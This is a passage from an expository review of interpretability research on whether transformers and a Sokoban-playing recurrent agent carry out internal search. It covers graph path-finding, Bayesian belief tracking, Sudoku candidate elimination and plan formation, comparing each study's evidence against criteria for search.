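Each token in a written search names one node, so the model has to commit to a branch every time it writes. Some researchers instead feed the network's output vector straight back in as the next input, without converting it into a token. This is a chain of continuous thought. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that it lets a two-layer transformer explore every branch at once. After c steps, the thought vector is

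t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v, summed over every node v in V_c,

where V_c is the set of nodes reachable from the start within c steps and u_v is the vector for node v. In the earlier maze, the first thought is the sum of the vectors for S, A and B, each multiplied by 1/√3, or 0.58. The second also contains C and E, and the multiplier falls to 1/√5, or 0.45. The first layer again copies both ends of every edge to one position. The second attends to edges whose source is already in the sum and adds their targets.

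This is breadth-first search, and it never takes more steps than the distance between the two nodes furthest apart. Zhu and colleagues compare that with order n² written steps for a graph of n nodes, the best result they knew of for fixed-depth transformers. Ma and Sojoudi's later construction narrows the gap by using depth-first search, which enters and leaves each node at most once and so needs no more than about 2n tokens.

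The thought vector records which nodes the search has reached, but not how it reached them. For example, the second thought includes E but doesn't show that the search got there through A. This is enough for Zhu and colleagues' task, which is only to determine which of two nodes can be reached from the start, but not for deciding whether to go to A or to B.

They also trained a two-layer network on problems with answers three or four steps away. With continuous thoughts, it was nearly perfect. With written steps, the same network solved about 75% and a 12-layer one solved 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. The trained network's attention roughly followed the construction. At the first step, edges that left reachable nodes received an average attention score of 2.12, against 0.04 for the others. By the fourth step, these averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while edges on the correct path received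 2.23.

The trained network gives more weight to candidates that lead to the goal, which looks somewhat like a score. Zhu and colleagues found a similar preference in a second network, which they trained to output a random node at the right distance at each step instead of the next node on the correct path. Training on the correct path therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the preference, and they leave it unexplained. They also report only attention scores and the similarity between thoughts and node vectors, so nobody knows whether the answer depends on the extra weight.

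A follow-up paper, *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), examines why training keeps several branches going when each example shows only one path. It analyses a simplified version of the network and tracks a number μ, which measures how strongly a thought attends to edges that leave the nodes reached so far. If μ is too small, the network cannot tell which edges come next, and if it is too large, nodes with many incoming edges crowd out the rest. With the usual softmax attention, a node with two such edges outweighs a node with one by a factor of e^μ, which is 2.7 when μ = 1 and 148 when μ = 5. The analysis shows that, under mild assumptions, μ first grows and then stays bounded, so weaker candidates keep some weight.

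### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, reverse-engineered a network that finds paths through trees. It has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. They trained it on 150,000 random binary trees of 16 nodes each, in which a node has at most two children. The prompt lists the edges, then a goal and the root, and the network has to write the path from the root to the goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children). On 15,000 new trees, it got the entire path right 99.7% of the time. The network cannot write out exploratory steps, because every node it writes is part of the answer, so it has to work out which child leads to the goal before it takes the first step.

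The network works up the tree from the goal, which avoids choosing between branches because a node may have two children but only one parent. Its first layer copies each edge's source onto the position of its target. A linear probe for the whole edge had an F1 score of 0.11 at that position before the first layer and 1.00 (perfect) after it. The network also copies the goal to the final position. From the second layer on, each layer contains what Brinkmann and colleagues call a deduction head, which attends to the edge that ends at the node reached so far and copies that edge's source. The second layer therefore finds the goal's parent, the third its grandparent, and the sixth the node five edges up.

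They tested this account with causal scrubbing. If it is right, the output of the head in layer 4 depends only on which node lies three edges above the goal. They replaced that output with one from a different tree that has the same node in that position, and did the equivalent for the other layers. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. On longer paths, the swap was still mostly harmless in the first four layers, but in the last two it made the network give wrong answers with high confidence. The heads in those two layers must therefore be doing something else on longer paths.

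For longer paths, the network also uses spare positions as working memory. These are positions whose tokens it doesn't need, such as commas, or whose information it has already copied elsewhere. It copies other nodes into them and climbs from those nodes in parallel. Suppose the final position has climbed from the goal G through C to B, while a spare position has climbed from B through E to A. Joining the two paths at B takes the network up to A in one step. This is the joining step from the doubling argument, but the network uses it only to supplement climbing one edge at a time.

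A probe could read these partial paths from the spare positions after layer 4, with an F1 score of 0.93. Brinkmann and colleagues then overwrote those positions with activations from other trees. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges and very little on paths of five, but it did a lot of damage on longer ones. The evidence is unusually good because the damage starts at the length where the main chain reaches its limit.

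The damage was only partial, because the last two layers also raise the scores of the current node's children if those children are not leaves. For every edge except those leaving the current node, the heads lower the target's score and raise the source's. A leaf is only a target, so its score drops, while for most other nodes the two effects roughly cancel. The current node's children avoid the reduction, so those with children of their own end up with higher scores. Brinkmann and colleagues call this one-step lookahead, but in the terms used here it is a heuristic, because it doesn't take into account whether a child leads to the goal and doesn't distinguish between two children that both have children of their own.

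The main mechanism clearly looks ahead, but it is not search, because each node has only one parent, so the climb never involves a choice. The partial chains are closer to search, since the network starts them before it is clear which will be useful, but they are pieces of a path, not alternative answers. (The recurrent Sokoban network, covered in a later section, extends its plans from both ends.) The analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards, though the training data listed them in shuffled order.

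### Merging sets of reachable nodes

In a general graph a node can have several incoming edges, so working backwards from the goal no longer avoids having to choose between edges. Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on directed graphs without loops. Given a start and a goal, the network had to name the next node on a path between them.

The training data made a large difference. In randomly generated graphs, a solver rarely needs to look more than one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did badly on harder cases even when its training had included some. Saparov and colleagues measure difficulty by the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter, because a solver can succeed either by finding the goal or by ruling out everything else. They built a balanced training set in which every level of difficulty is equally common and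 simple heuristics don't help. After training on 883 million such examples, with graphs of up to 41 nodes, a six-layer network was close to perfect on all their test sets. This seems consistent with the conclusion stated in the title of *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data* (2025).

They suspected that the network had learned to store, at each node's position, a set of nodes reachable from it, and to merge these sets from layer to layer. In a chain 1→2→3→4→5, node 1 might start with {1, 2} and node 2 with {2, 3}. In one layer, node 1 attends to node 2, which is at the edge of its set, and takes the union, {1, 2, 3}. If node 3's set has grown to {3, 4, 5} by then, the next layer gives node 1 the whole chain. The reach can double with each layer, as in the eight-edge example, except that a position holds every branch instead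 of a single stretch. Once the sets are large enough, any neighbour of the start whose set contains the goal is a good next step.

To check this, they reconstructed the network's computation one input at a time. They first set individual attention weights to zero or to a large value, and kept the weights that mattered to the answer or to another weight that mattered to it. For each of these weights, they replaced node names and blanked out positions in the input to learn what information it depended on. Then, starting from the first layer, they kept only the operations whose inputs could be accounted for by earlier operations and whose results reached the output. They counted an input to the network as explained if an unbroken chain of merges connected every node on the path from start to goal with the final answer.

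Saparov and colleagues did this for 2,000 inputs. They found set-merging in almost all the examples they tried on trained networks, but not in a network with random weights. The comparison with the random network doesn't rule out a second mechanism running alongside set-merging, as they acknowledge. The procedure discards any operation that is neither a merge nor a suitable copy, so it could miss such a mechanism.

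The merging was also less efficient than the ideal version, because many merges combined smaller sets than the ones available at that layer. The networks had more layers than they needed, so training never required them to be efficient. This may be why a network trained on difficulties up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing harder.

With eight layers and a fixed width, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the maximum graph size increased. Saparov and colleagues also fixed the maximum size at 31 nodes and trained networks with widely varying numbers of parameters. The larger networks got stuck at the same poor solution sooner but found the good one no faster. Letting the networks write out a depth-first search made the task easier, and three layers were then enough, but larger graphs were still difficult. All these networks were small, and Saparov and colleagues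 acknowledge that much larger ones, or a gradual increase in difficulty during training, might do better.

The obstacle seems to be that gradient descent rarely finds the right weights, although they exist. Too little depth is probably not the reason, since a path through 31 nodes has at most 30 edges, which five doublings would cover. Brinkmann and colleagues' network shows a milder form of the same problem. Four doublings would cover any path in a 16-node tree, which has at most 15 edges, but the network mostly learned to climb one edge per layer.

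Theoretical results match findings from trained networks most closely on the first layer, which pairs the ends of each edge. Ma and Sojoudi assume such a layer, Zhu and colleagues both construct one and see it in a trained network's attention, and Brinkmann and colleagues found one with a probe. Theory and experiment match less closely on learning. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a small transformer learns depth-first search for any graph of a given size, while Saparov and colleagues found that small transformers struggled to learn it as graphs got bigger. These results are compatible because the proof starts with the pairing layer already in place, whereas Saparov's networks had to learn everything. The difference suggests that the proof leaves out much of what makes the task hard in practice.

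### Traces of the path not taken

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that has settled on one correct path retains information about another, which none of these experiments did. Each prompt contains two correct paths and a decoy that shares no nodes with either. The researchers looked only at cases where the network wrote one of the correct paths, and measured how much its activations on the prompt revealed about the other.

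Activations are too long and detailed to compare directly, so they trained an autoencoder to compress all the prompt's activations, from every layer but the last, into one code from a fixed list. A second autoencoder did the same for whole paths. They then computed the mutual information between the two codes,

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. If each code has two equally likely values and they always match, the mutual information is one bit. If they are independent, it is zero.

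The table shows the ratio of information about the unused correct path to information about the decoy, and the share of prompts the network solved. Short paths have four nodes and long paths have six. In multi-token training, the network learns to predict several upcoming tokens at once instead of only the next one.

| Training | Ratio, short paths | Solved | Ratio, long paths | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
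| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Multi-token | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the activations carry more information about the correct path that the network didn't take than about the decoy. Within each task, the network that solved more prompts also had the higher ratio, though two pairs of networks are weak evidence. The ratios also don't show the absolute amounts of information. A ratio of 7.60 could mean 0.76 bits against 0.10, or 0.076 against 0.010.

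This doesn't necessarily mean the network considered the other path. A network that marked every node from which the goal can be reached would mark both correct paths and leave out any decoy that doesn't lead to the goal. It would score well on this measure without ever comparing the two paths. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also made no interventions, so the information about the other path may have played no part in the answer. They don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and use it only for comparisons within one setting.

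The same method showed that, on short paths, the prompt's activations contained more information about the second of the two intermediate nodes than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues think this resembles working backwards from the goal, which would fit what Brinkmann and colleagues found in trees. In a separate task with an artificial grammar, where each token depends mostly on its neighbours, the information about upcoming tokens fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. How far ahead a network prepares seems to depend heavily on what its training task required.

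### Does finding what is reachable count as search?

Set-merging works out the consequences of several candidates at once, but it seems to lack a score for them. Each node is either in the set or not, so a network that relies on the sets alone cannot distinguish a short route from a long one.

One could reply that yes and no are also scores, though very coarse ones. The network tests each neighbour of the start by where it leads and picks one that passes. Someone who tries keys until one opens the door is searching, even though each key either works or doesn't. Unlike the image classifier discussed earlier, such a network evaluates its options by the consequences it has computed for them.

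A better objection is that the sets are the same whatever the goal is. If the network computes everything that is reachable from every node and only then checks for the goal, most of its work looks more like building a new lookup table for each graph than like searching. But breadth-first search also explores without regard to where the goal is and stops when it reaches it, and it would be odd to deny that it is a search. On balance, set-merging followed by a check for the goal seems to qualify as a minimal kind of search, with a two-valued score. This does not show whether the network can tell a good plan from a better one.

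| Study | Future steps | Consequences | Several candidates | Scores | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues | used | used | no | no, apart from the leaf heuristic | no alternatives to choose from |
| Saparov and colleagues | used | used | yes, as sets | reachable or not | yes |
| Zhu and colleagues, trained network | present | present | yes, as a weighted sum | suggested by the weights | only between two given destinations |
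| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | present | not tested | present | not tested | not tested |

The training tasks may explain the missing scores better than any general property of transformers does. A tree has only one path to the goal, so Brinkmann and colleagues' network had no alternative paths to compare. When a graph had several paths, Saparov and colleagues picked one at random as the correct answer for training, so their networks gained nothing by preferring the shorter one.

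Networks can learn to compute graded scores when the task requires them. *MINAR* (2026) examines a graph neural network trained to predict the shortest distance from one node to every other, and finds a small circuit that carries out the Bellman-Ford algorithm. This algorithm keeps the best distance found so far for each node and replaces it whenever a route through a neighbour is shorter. In the maze, E can be reached at a distance of 2 through A or 3 through C, so the algorithm keeps the 2. This does compare candidates, but finding distances inside the network is less surprising because it was trained to output them. A more informative test would be to train a transformer to name only the first step of the shortest path, and then look for distances inside it.

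## Search over beliefs in networks with a known right answer

A network that predicts a stream of data can do no better than keep track of how likely each explanation of the data is. It has no goal to check candidates against, unlike a network that looks for a path.

Suppose the earlier bag, with its fair coin and its two-headed coin, also holds a bent coin that lands heads three times in four. Someone draws one of the three at random, tosses it twice and gets heads, then tails. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the result under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so they add up to 1.

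| Hypothesis | At the start | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/7 |
| Bent | 1/3 | 3/9 | 3/7 |
| Two heads | 1/3 | 4/9 | 0 |

The two-headed coin is the most likely after the first toss, but the second toss rules it out. The other two coins remain possible, with new weights. The last column is the belief state, which contains everything needed to predict the next toss. The chance of heads is 4/7 × 1/2 + 3/7 × 3/4 = 17/28, or about 61%.

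A language model may do something similar with hypotheses about who wrote a text or where the story is going, but nobody can compute the correct belief state for a novel. With synthetic data, researchers write the program that generates the tokens, so they can compute the exact belief state after each token and compare it with the network's activations.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) began this line of work in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on tokens from hidden Markov models, which move at random among a few hidden states and emit a token with each move. The transformers receive only the tokens.

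One of their examples is a machine that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who arrives at an unknown moment gives each of the three stages a probability of 1/3. If the first token is a 1, the machine was not at the fixed 0. The fixed 1 stage always emits a 1, and the random stage does so half the time, so the observer now gives a probability of 2/3 to the random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the second token is also a 1, it must be the random bit, so the fixed 0 comes next.

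In general, let η be the belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the machine, when in state i, emits token x and moves to state j. The new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Unlike the coin in the bag, the hidden fact changes while the observer is learning about it, and the formula handles both the evidence and the change.

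With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues used linear regression, which works like a linear probe that predicts numbers, to map the final layer's 64 activations to the three probabilities, and the predicted points formed the fractal. They also did so when the map was fitted on 20% of the inputs and tested on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the predicted points collapsed to a point in the centre of the triangle.

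Different belief states can give the same next-token prediction, which makes it possible to test whether the map reflects the belief states themselves or only the predictions that depend on them. In the 0, 1, random machine, an observer who has seen nothing expects 0 and 1 equally, and so does one who has seen a 1 and then a 0. The second observer will know the machine's state for certain after one more token, while the first may not. For the test, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token predictions. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) far better than distances between next-token predictions (0.31). No single layer held the whole belief state, though, so the researchers had to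 combine all the layers to recover it. The final layer doesn't need to keep distinctions that don't affect the next-token prediction.

These results show that the network represents several hypotheses and a probability for each, but not how it updates the probabilities. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for a circuit that performs Bayesian updating. They also did not intervene on the representation to see whether the network uses it.

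### Beliefs about two processes at once

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) included an intervention and used harder data. They connected two random processes so that each one's output became the other's input, and trained a transformer on the combined stream. A linear probe on the final layer predicted the exact belief state of each process with an R² of at least 0.992.

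They then replaced the network's belief about one process with the belief from a different sequence and left its belief about the other process unchanged. If the network uses these beliefs, its prediction should move to the one that Bayes' rule gives for the new combination. The patch closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and that one. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave predictions in between. The method didn't work for every process they tried, so the result may not hold for belief representations in general.

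The networks also represented the beliefs in surprisingly few dimensions. Five interacting agents that can each be in one of nine configurations have 9⁵ = 59,049 joint configurations, so a belief state that gives a probability to each needs 59,048 independent numbers. But Ehrlich and colleagues prove that, if the beliefs start out independent and the observer sees everything the agents emit, the joint belief is always the product of the separate beliefs about each agent, so five lists of eight numbers, 40 in all, are enough. In networks trained on three to five agents, the activations mainly occupied a number of dimensions within one of what separate lists would need. In another experiment, the researchers hid one agent's outputs, so the joint belief was no longer a product of separate ones, and the networks used more dimensions in all ten comparisons.

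This is relevant to the earlier worry that candidates may be present in a form that is hard to recognize. An experimenter who looked for the 59,049 joint hypotheses one by one would not find them, even though the network assigns a probability to each.

### Three proposed stages of elimination

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tried to find out how the updating happens. They call their tasks "wind tunnels" because the conditions are controlled and the right answer is known. In one task, a secret code pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. The network is given some of the pairs and has to predict the output for a new input. Every unused output is equally likely, so after 12 pairs eight options remain, an uncertainty of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In the other main task, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five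 states and starts with a description of that model.

The measure of success was the difference between the network's uncertainty and the exact value at each position. On the code task, the average error was 0.003 bits. On the hidden Markov task, it was 0.000075 bits for sequences of the training length, 20 observations, and rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 and 0.029 at 50. The 0.000075-bit error may be so small in large part because of tuning. Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer of about the same size to compare it with other architectures, and its error on the hidden Markov task was 0.049 bits, about 650 times as large.

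The network can also solve the code task without considering any of the 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) possible codes, which are far too many to memorise. Sharing the probability equally among the outputs that have not appeared gives the exact answer. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, did almost as well as the transformer on this task (0.009 bits against 0.007) but failed on the hidden Markov task. The hidden Markov task seems to be much better evidence of weighing hypotheses, because the network cannot have learned in advance how strongly a token supports each hidden state and has to work that out from the description.

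Agarwal and colleagues propose that the computation has three stages.

1. Layer 0, the first, sets up a frame of hypotheses. It gives each input token a key (the vector that attention matches against) almost at right angles to the others, so later layers can look each one up separately. Removing a single attention head in this layer did more damage than removing any other head.
2. The middle layers suppress hypotheses that don't fit the evidence. With depth, attention narrows from many keys to a few. Removing any whole layer raised the error more than tenfold.
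3. The late layers refine the confidence. Between two checkpoints late in training, the attention patterns hardly changed, while attention outputs spread out along a curve ordered by the remaining uncertainty. Predictions improved most where few options were left.

The evidence for a frame in layer 0 is reasonable. The case for the middle stage is weaker, because a large error after removing a layer shows that the layer matters but not that it was eliminating hypotheses. The narrowing of attention is also hard to interpret in the code task, because attention can only reach tokens that have already appeared, while the outputs still possible are the ones that have not yet appeared as answers. The evidence for the late stage is a comparison between two moments in training, with no ablation to support it. One ablation even fits the claim poorly. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a hidden Markov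 network with no attention in its top two layers, its error was 0.0016 bits at the training length but 1.79 bits at 50 observations, so late attention seems to do more in that task than refine a finished answer.

Other networks trained for approximate Bayesian inference don't seem to depend on every layer. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) studied six transformers that predict labels for rows of a table after seeing labelled examples, and found considerable redundancy across layers. They also trained a model that runs a single layer repeatedly. It performed about as well as a six-layer model while using a fifth as many parameters. If repeating one layer is enough, the task doesn't require a fixed division of labour between early, middle and late layers.

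### Five beliefs squeezed into three

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) give the clearest account of the arithmetic. They trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three symbols. One symbol stands for a cause, which is + or − with equal probability. The other two stand for effects, each of which matches the cause with probability p. The symbols come in random order, so the network sometimes sees both effects first and has to infer the cause.

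With p = 0.8, one + effect gives odds of 4 to 1 that the cause is +. Two + effects give odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, and two effects that disagree cancel out. In log-odds, each effect adds or subtracts λ = ln(p/(1 − p)), so before the cause appears the correct belief takes one of five values: −2λ, −λ, 0, λ or 2λ.

After the attention layer, the network's belief takes only three values, for plus, minus and undecided, because attention averages the evidence instead of adding it up, and the average of two pluses is the same as one plus. The network recovers the difference between one effect and two at the end, through a standard step called layer normalisation, which divides the activations by their overall size. When two effects have appeared, the parts of the activations that identify the symbols partly cancel, which makes the activations smaller overall. Dividing by this smaller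 size scales up the belief, so two agreeing effects produce a stronger belief than one.

This method is only approximately correct. Each network had three sets of symbols, with p at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. For one set, the researchers never trained the network to infer the cause from both effects. On those cases the activations shrank only 67% as much as on the others, and the network was less confident than it should have been. It still did far better than a random baseline, so most of the method generalized to the untrained cases.

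Mohammadpour and Franke also added amounts of belief directly to the activations after one effect, and checked what the network then predicted for the other effect. If q is the probability of a + cause and r the probability that the other effect is +, Bayes' rule requires

2r − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If p and q are both 0.8, r should be 0.68. The predictions followed this relation as the researchers varied the belief, most closely when p was highest. The network therefore uses the same belief to predict both the cause and the other effect.

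### Crossing out digits in Sudoku

Sudoku makes elimination easier to see, because each hypothesis is a digit in a cell. The solver fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A cell's candidates are the digits that don't yet appear in its row, column or box.

Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, trained an eight-layer transformer on the order in which a solving program filled the cells of Sudoku puzzles. Five of the program's seven techniques only narrow down a cell's candidates, and the training data left those steps out. The digits that the network scored highest for a cell still matched the program's candidates. This shows that the candidates are present in the network, but not how it eliminated the other digits, because any network that has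 learned to avoid illegal digits will rank the legal ones higher.

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, studied a network of the same design that solved 97.5% of its test puzzles. In layers 4 to 6, linear probes recovered every cell's candidate set without error. The network appears to build these sets from simpler facts, such as "row 3 already has a 7", which the probes also recovered without error. On each of 300 boards, Kniazev and Fijalkow altered three of these facts inside the network, so that the digit it was about to write seemed to be in the cell's row, column and box already. The network changed its choice 99% of the time.

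Some attention heads do the crossing out. They cover particular rows, columns or boxes and lower the scores of digits already placed there. Disabling three of these heads, one at a time, raised the scores of illegal digits in the region each head covered by 0.94 to 1.69 on a log scale, which multiplies their odds relative to an unaffected digit by 2.6 to 5.4. In a region of the same kind that the head did not cover, the scores fell slightly. This comparison gives causal evidence of elimination with a matched control, which the wind-tunnel ablations lack.

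The network selects the digit for a cell first and then selects which cell to fill. When only one digit is possible in a cell, that digit nearly always has the highest score of the nine before the last part of the final layer. In that last part, 91 neurons, one or two for each cell, detect that a cell has a single candidate left and raise the scores of all nine digits in it equally, which selects the cell. On boards with two such cells, disabling the neurons for the cell the network was about to fill lowered the probability of the correct move there by 0.59 and hardly affected the score of the correct move in the other cell.

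This elimination removes only digits that clash with something already on the board. Harder puzzles require the solver to guess a cell's digit, follow the consequences, and go back if they lead to a contradiction. The network was trained to write out such guesses as text, including the failed ones, and Kniazev and Fijalkow did not look for them inside a forward pass.

A network can score the digits for each cell well and still produce an inconsistent grid. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) examines a recurrent Sudoku network that picks the highest-scoring digit for each cell independently. It failed on 469 of 1,000 puzzles, each time filling the whole grid but breaking the rules. A backtracking program restricted to the network's top four digits per cell then solved 223 of the failed puzzles. The researchers chose the number four using the same puzzles, so this result may somewhat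 overstate the gain.

Elimination often has to happen in rounds, since crossing out one digit can leave another cell with a single option. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) builds this process into a network with 729 outputs, one for each digit in each cell, each estimating whether that digit is still possible there. The network solved 99.9% of a set of hard puzzles with 16 rounds and 48% with one. This shows that the method works, but it is little evidence of what ordinary training produces, because the network's designers built in the elimination.

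### Is updating a belief a search?

In statistics, *filtering* means computing a belief state from the evidence so far. Whether it also counts as search depends on how much weight one gives each criterion.

| Study | Several hypotheses | What they imply | Scores | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shai and colleagues | present | not tested | present | no |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | used | used | used | no |
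| Agarwal and colleagues | suggested | suggested | suggested | no |
| Mohammadpour and Franke | used, as one balance | used | used | no |
| Kniazev and Fijalkow | used | clashes with the board | used | yes |

The case for calling this search is that the network keeps several candidates, gives each a graded score and discards those that the evidence rules out. The graph networks give only yes-or-no scores. Search also doesn't have to generate its candidates one at a time, as binary search shows.

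A program that needs a single answer can supply the missing selection step by taking the most probable hypothesis. That step alone would not make the process a search, just as picking the highest score did not make the image classifier one.

The better argument for filtering is that a search scores candidates by working out their consequences, while an update can skip that step. In Mohammadpour and Franke's networks, the vector for each symbol already contains the weight of that piece of evidence, and the vectors for + and − lie further apart where p is higher. The network doesn't have to compute what a + cause would have produced, because training has turned the answer into a fixed number. The patching results don't contradict this, because they show that beliefs determine predictions, not that the network compares each hypothesis's prediction with what happened and rescores the hypothesis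 accordingly.

Agarwal and colleagues' hidden Markov task is the hardest case for this argument, because each sequence comes from a new machine and training therefore cannot fix the weights of evidence in advance. Even there, the five hidden states are given at the start, and every one gets the same update at each step. The network never has to generate a hypothesis or choose which to examine next. The researchers describe their finding as "filtering and elimination, not general Bayesian model selection".

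The definition of search used here requires selection, so belief updating by itself is only filtering. It can supply the candidates and scores for a search, as it seems to in the Sudoku network. That network comes closest to search because it eliminates candidates and then commits to one. A firmer case would need a task with too many hypotheses to hold at once, even in compressed form, so that a network could only do well by trying some, dropping them and coming up with others.

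## Planning in a network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid of walls and open squares until every box stands on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so some mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved again, and a box in a corridor may cut the player off from part of the level.

Sokoban has far more candidate plans than a network could hold at once. An open 8 × 8 grid with four boxes and a player has about 38 million possible positions. The median solution in the standard set of training levels takes 30 moves. With four directions per move, there are 4³⁰ (about 10¹⁸) sequences of that length, so any player has to leave nearly all of them unexamined.

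*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez et al., 2019) introduced a network for such problems, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC). The DRC is a model-free agent, which learns from reward alone, without built-in game rules or a built-in planning procedure. It loses 0.1 points for each move and 1 point for pushing a box off a target. It gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level.

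Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. A layer updates each number from the values on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The network runs through its three layers three times per move, which makes nine rounds of computation. Each run through the layers is called a tick.

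*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a DRC after 250 million moves of training. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC with 1.29 million weights for two billion moves, and it solves 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones.

### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues found that the DRC solves more levels if it has time to compute before it moves. To give it time, an experimenter shows it the same board repeatedly and ignores the moves it chooses. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six of these thinking steps improved performance on medium levels by 4.7%, and that performance declined slightly beyond 16 steps. Levels with long solutions benefited most. The extra time seems to help mainly by preventing greedy moves. On levels that the network solved only with six thinking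 steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early without them.

Bush and colleagues built levels in which one box and target stand at the mouth of a dead-end corridor and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the near target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor, which makes the level impossible to finish. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps respectively to solve at least half of the levels.

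The agent also sometimes takes extra time without being made to, by walking in a loop back to its starting square without touching a box. It usually does this within the first five moves of a level. A four-move loop lowers the score by 0.4 points. Finishing a level earns 10, so if we ignore the discount on later rewards, the loop raises the expected score when it increases the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points.

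Taufeeque and colleagues give several reasons to think this pacing gives the network more time to compute. Six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then made the same moves it had made after the loop for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. They also trained agents that could stand still, with a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 points per step. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agents stood still instead of walking in loops, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant. Some loops are probably accidents, since a few persisted even when standing still carried the smaller penalty.

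These results show that the network does useful computation before it acts, but not that it searches. Information travels only one square per layer, apart from a summary of the whole board that the network receives once per move, so any rule that depends on distant squares takes time. In the corridor levels, a signal could spread from the far box to the entrance, marking each square on the way to be kept clear. This would take longer in a longer corridor, and the agent would avoid the bad push without comparing two plans. The network might also repeatedly improve a single plan. The thinking time a level needed did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. This is only weak evidence against search, because a network that searches with different heuristics might need more time on different levels.

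### Reading a plan square by square

To find out what changes during the extra time, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to make two predictions about each square. The first is whether the agent will step onto it again and, if so, from which direction. The second is whether the agent will push a box off it and, if so, which way. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never, and the labels come from what the agent did later in the same level.

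A probe reads only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square and has 160 parameters, so it has little capacity to work out a route itself. As a control, Bush and colleagues trained probes on the raw board, and these did far worse. Giving the probes the surrounding squares as input helped the control probes a great deal but hardly helped the probes on the network. The network therefore seems to store the plan for each square in the numbers it holds for that square.

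Accuracy would be misleading here because the correct answer for most squares is "never". Both groups therefore used F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false arrows. On hard levels, similar probes by Taufeeque and colleagues scored 86.4% for box pushes and 72.3% for the agent's steps. The box probe predicted over 90% of pushes 50 moves ahead.

If we draw the probe's outputs on the board as arrows, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these paths form tick by tick. Some grow forward from a box, others grow backward from a target (as in Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing transformer), and several can grow at once. Averaged over 1,000 levels, the arrows predicted the agent's future actions steadily better over 15 ticks of thinking time.

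The arrows also change direction in ways that look like evaluation. In one level, the first plan takes a box down a short corridor to a target. This plan would fail because the box would block the corridor and the agent could not reach the other side of the box. Within a few ticks, the arrows switch to a longer route that works. In another level, the arrows first lead two boxes to the same target, although one of the boxes can reach only that target. The arrows for the other box then turn towards a free target.

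Bush and colleagues also tested boards unlike any in training. The network formed routes from boxes to targets even when the board had no agent, though in some cases the routes later vanished for reasons nobody has explained. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows switched to it only in some levels. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some plans as finished.

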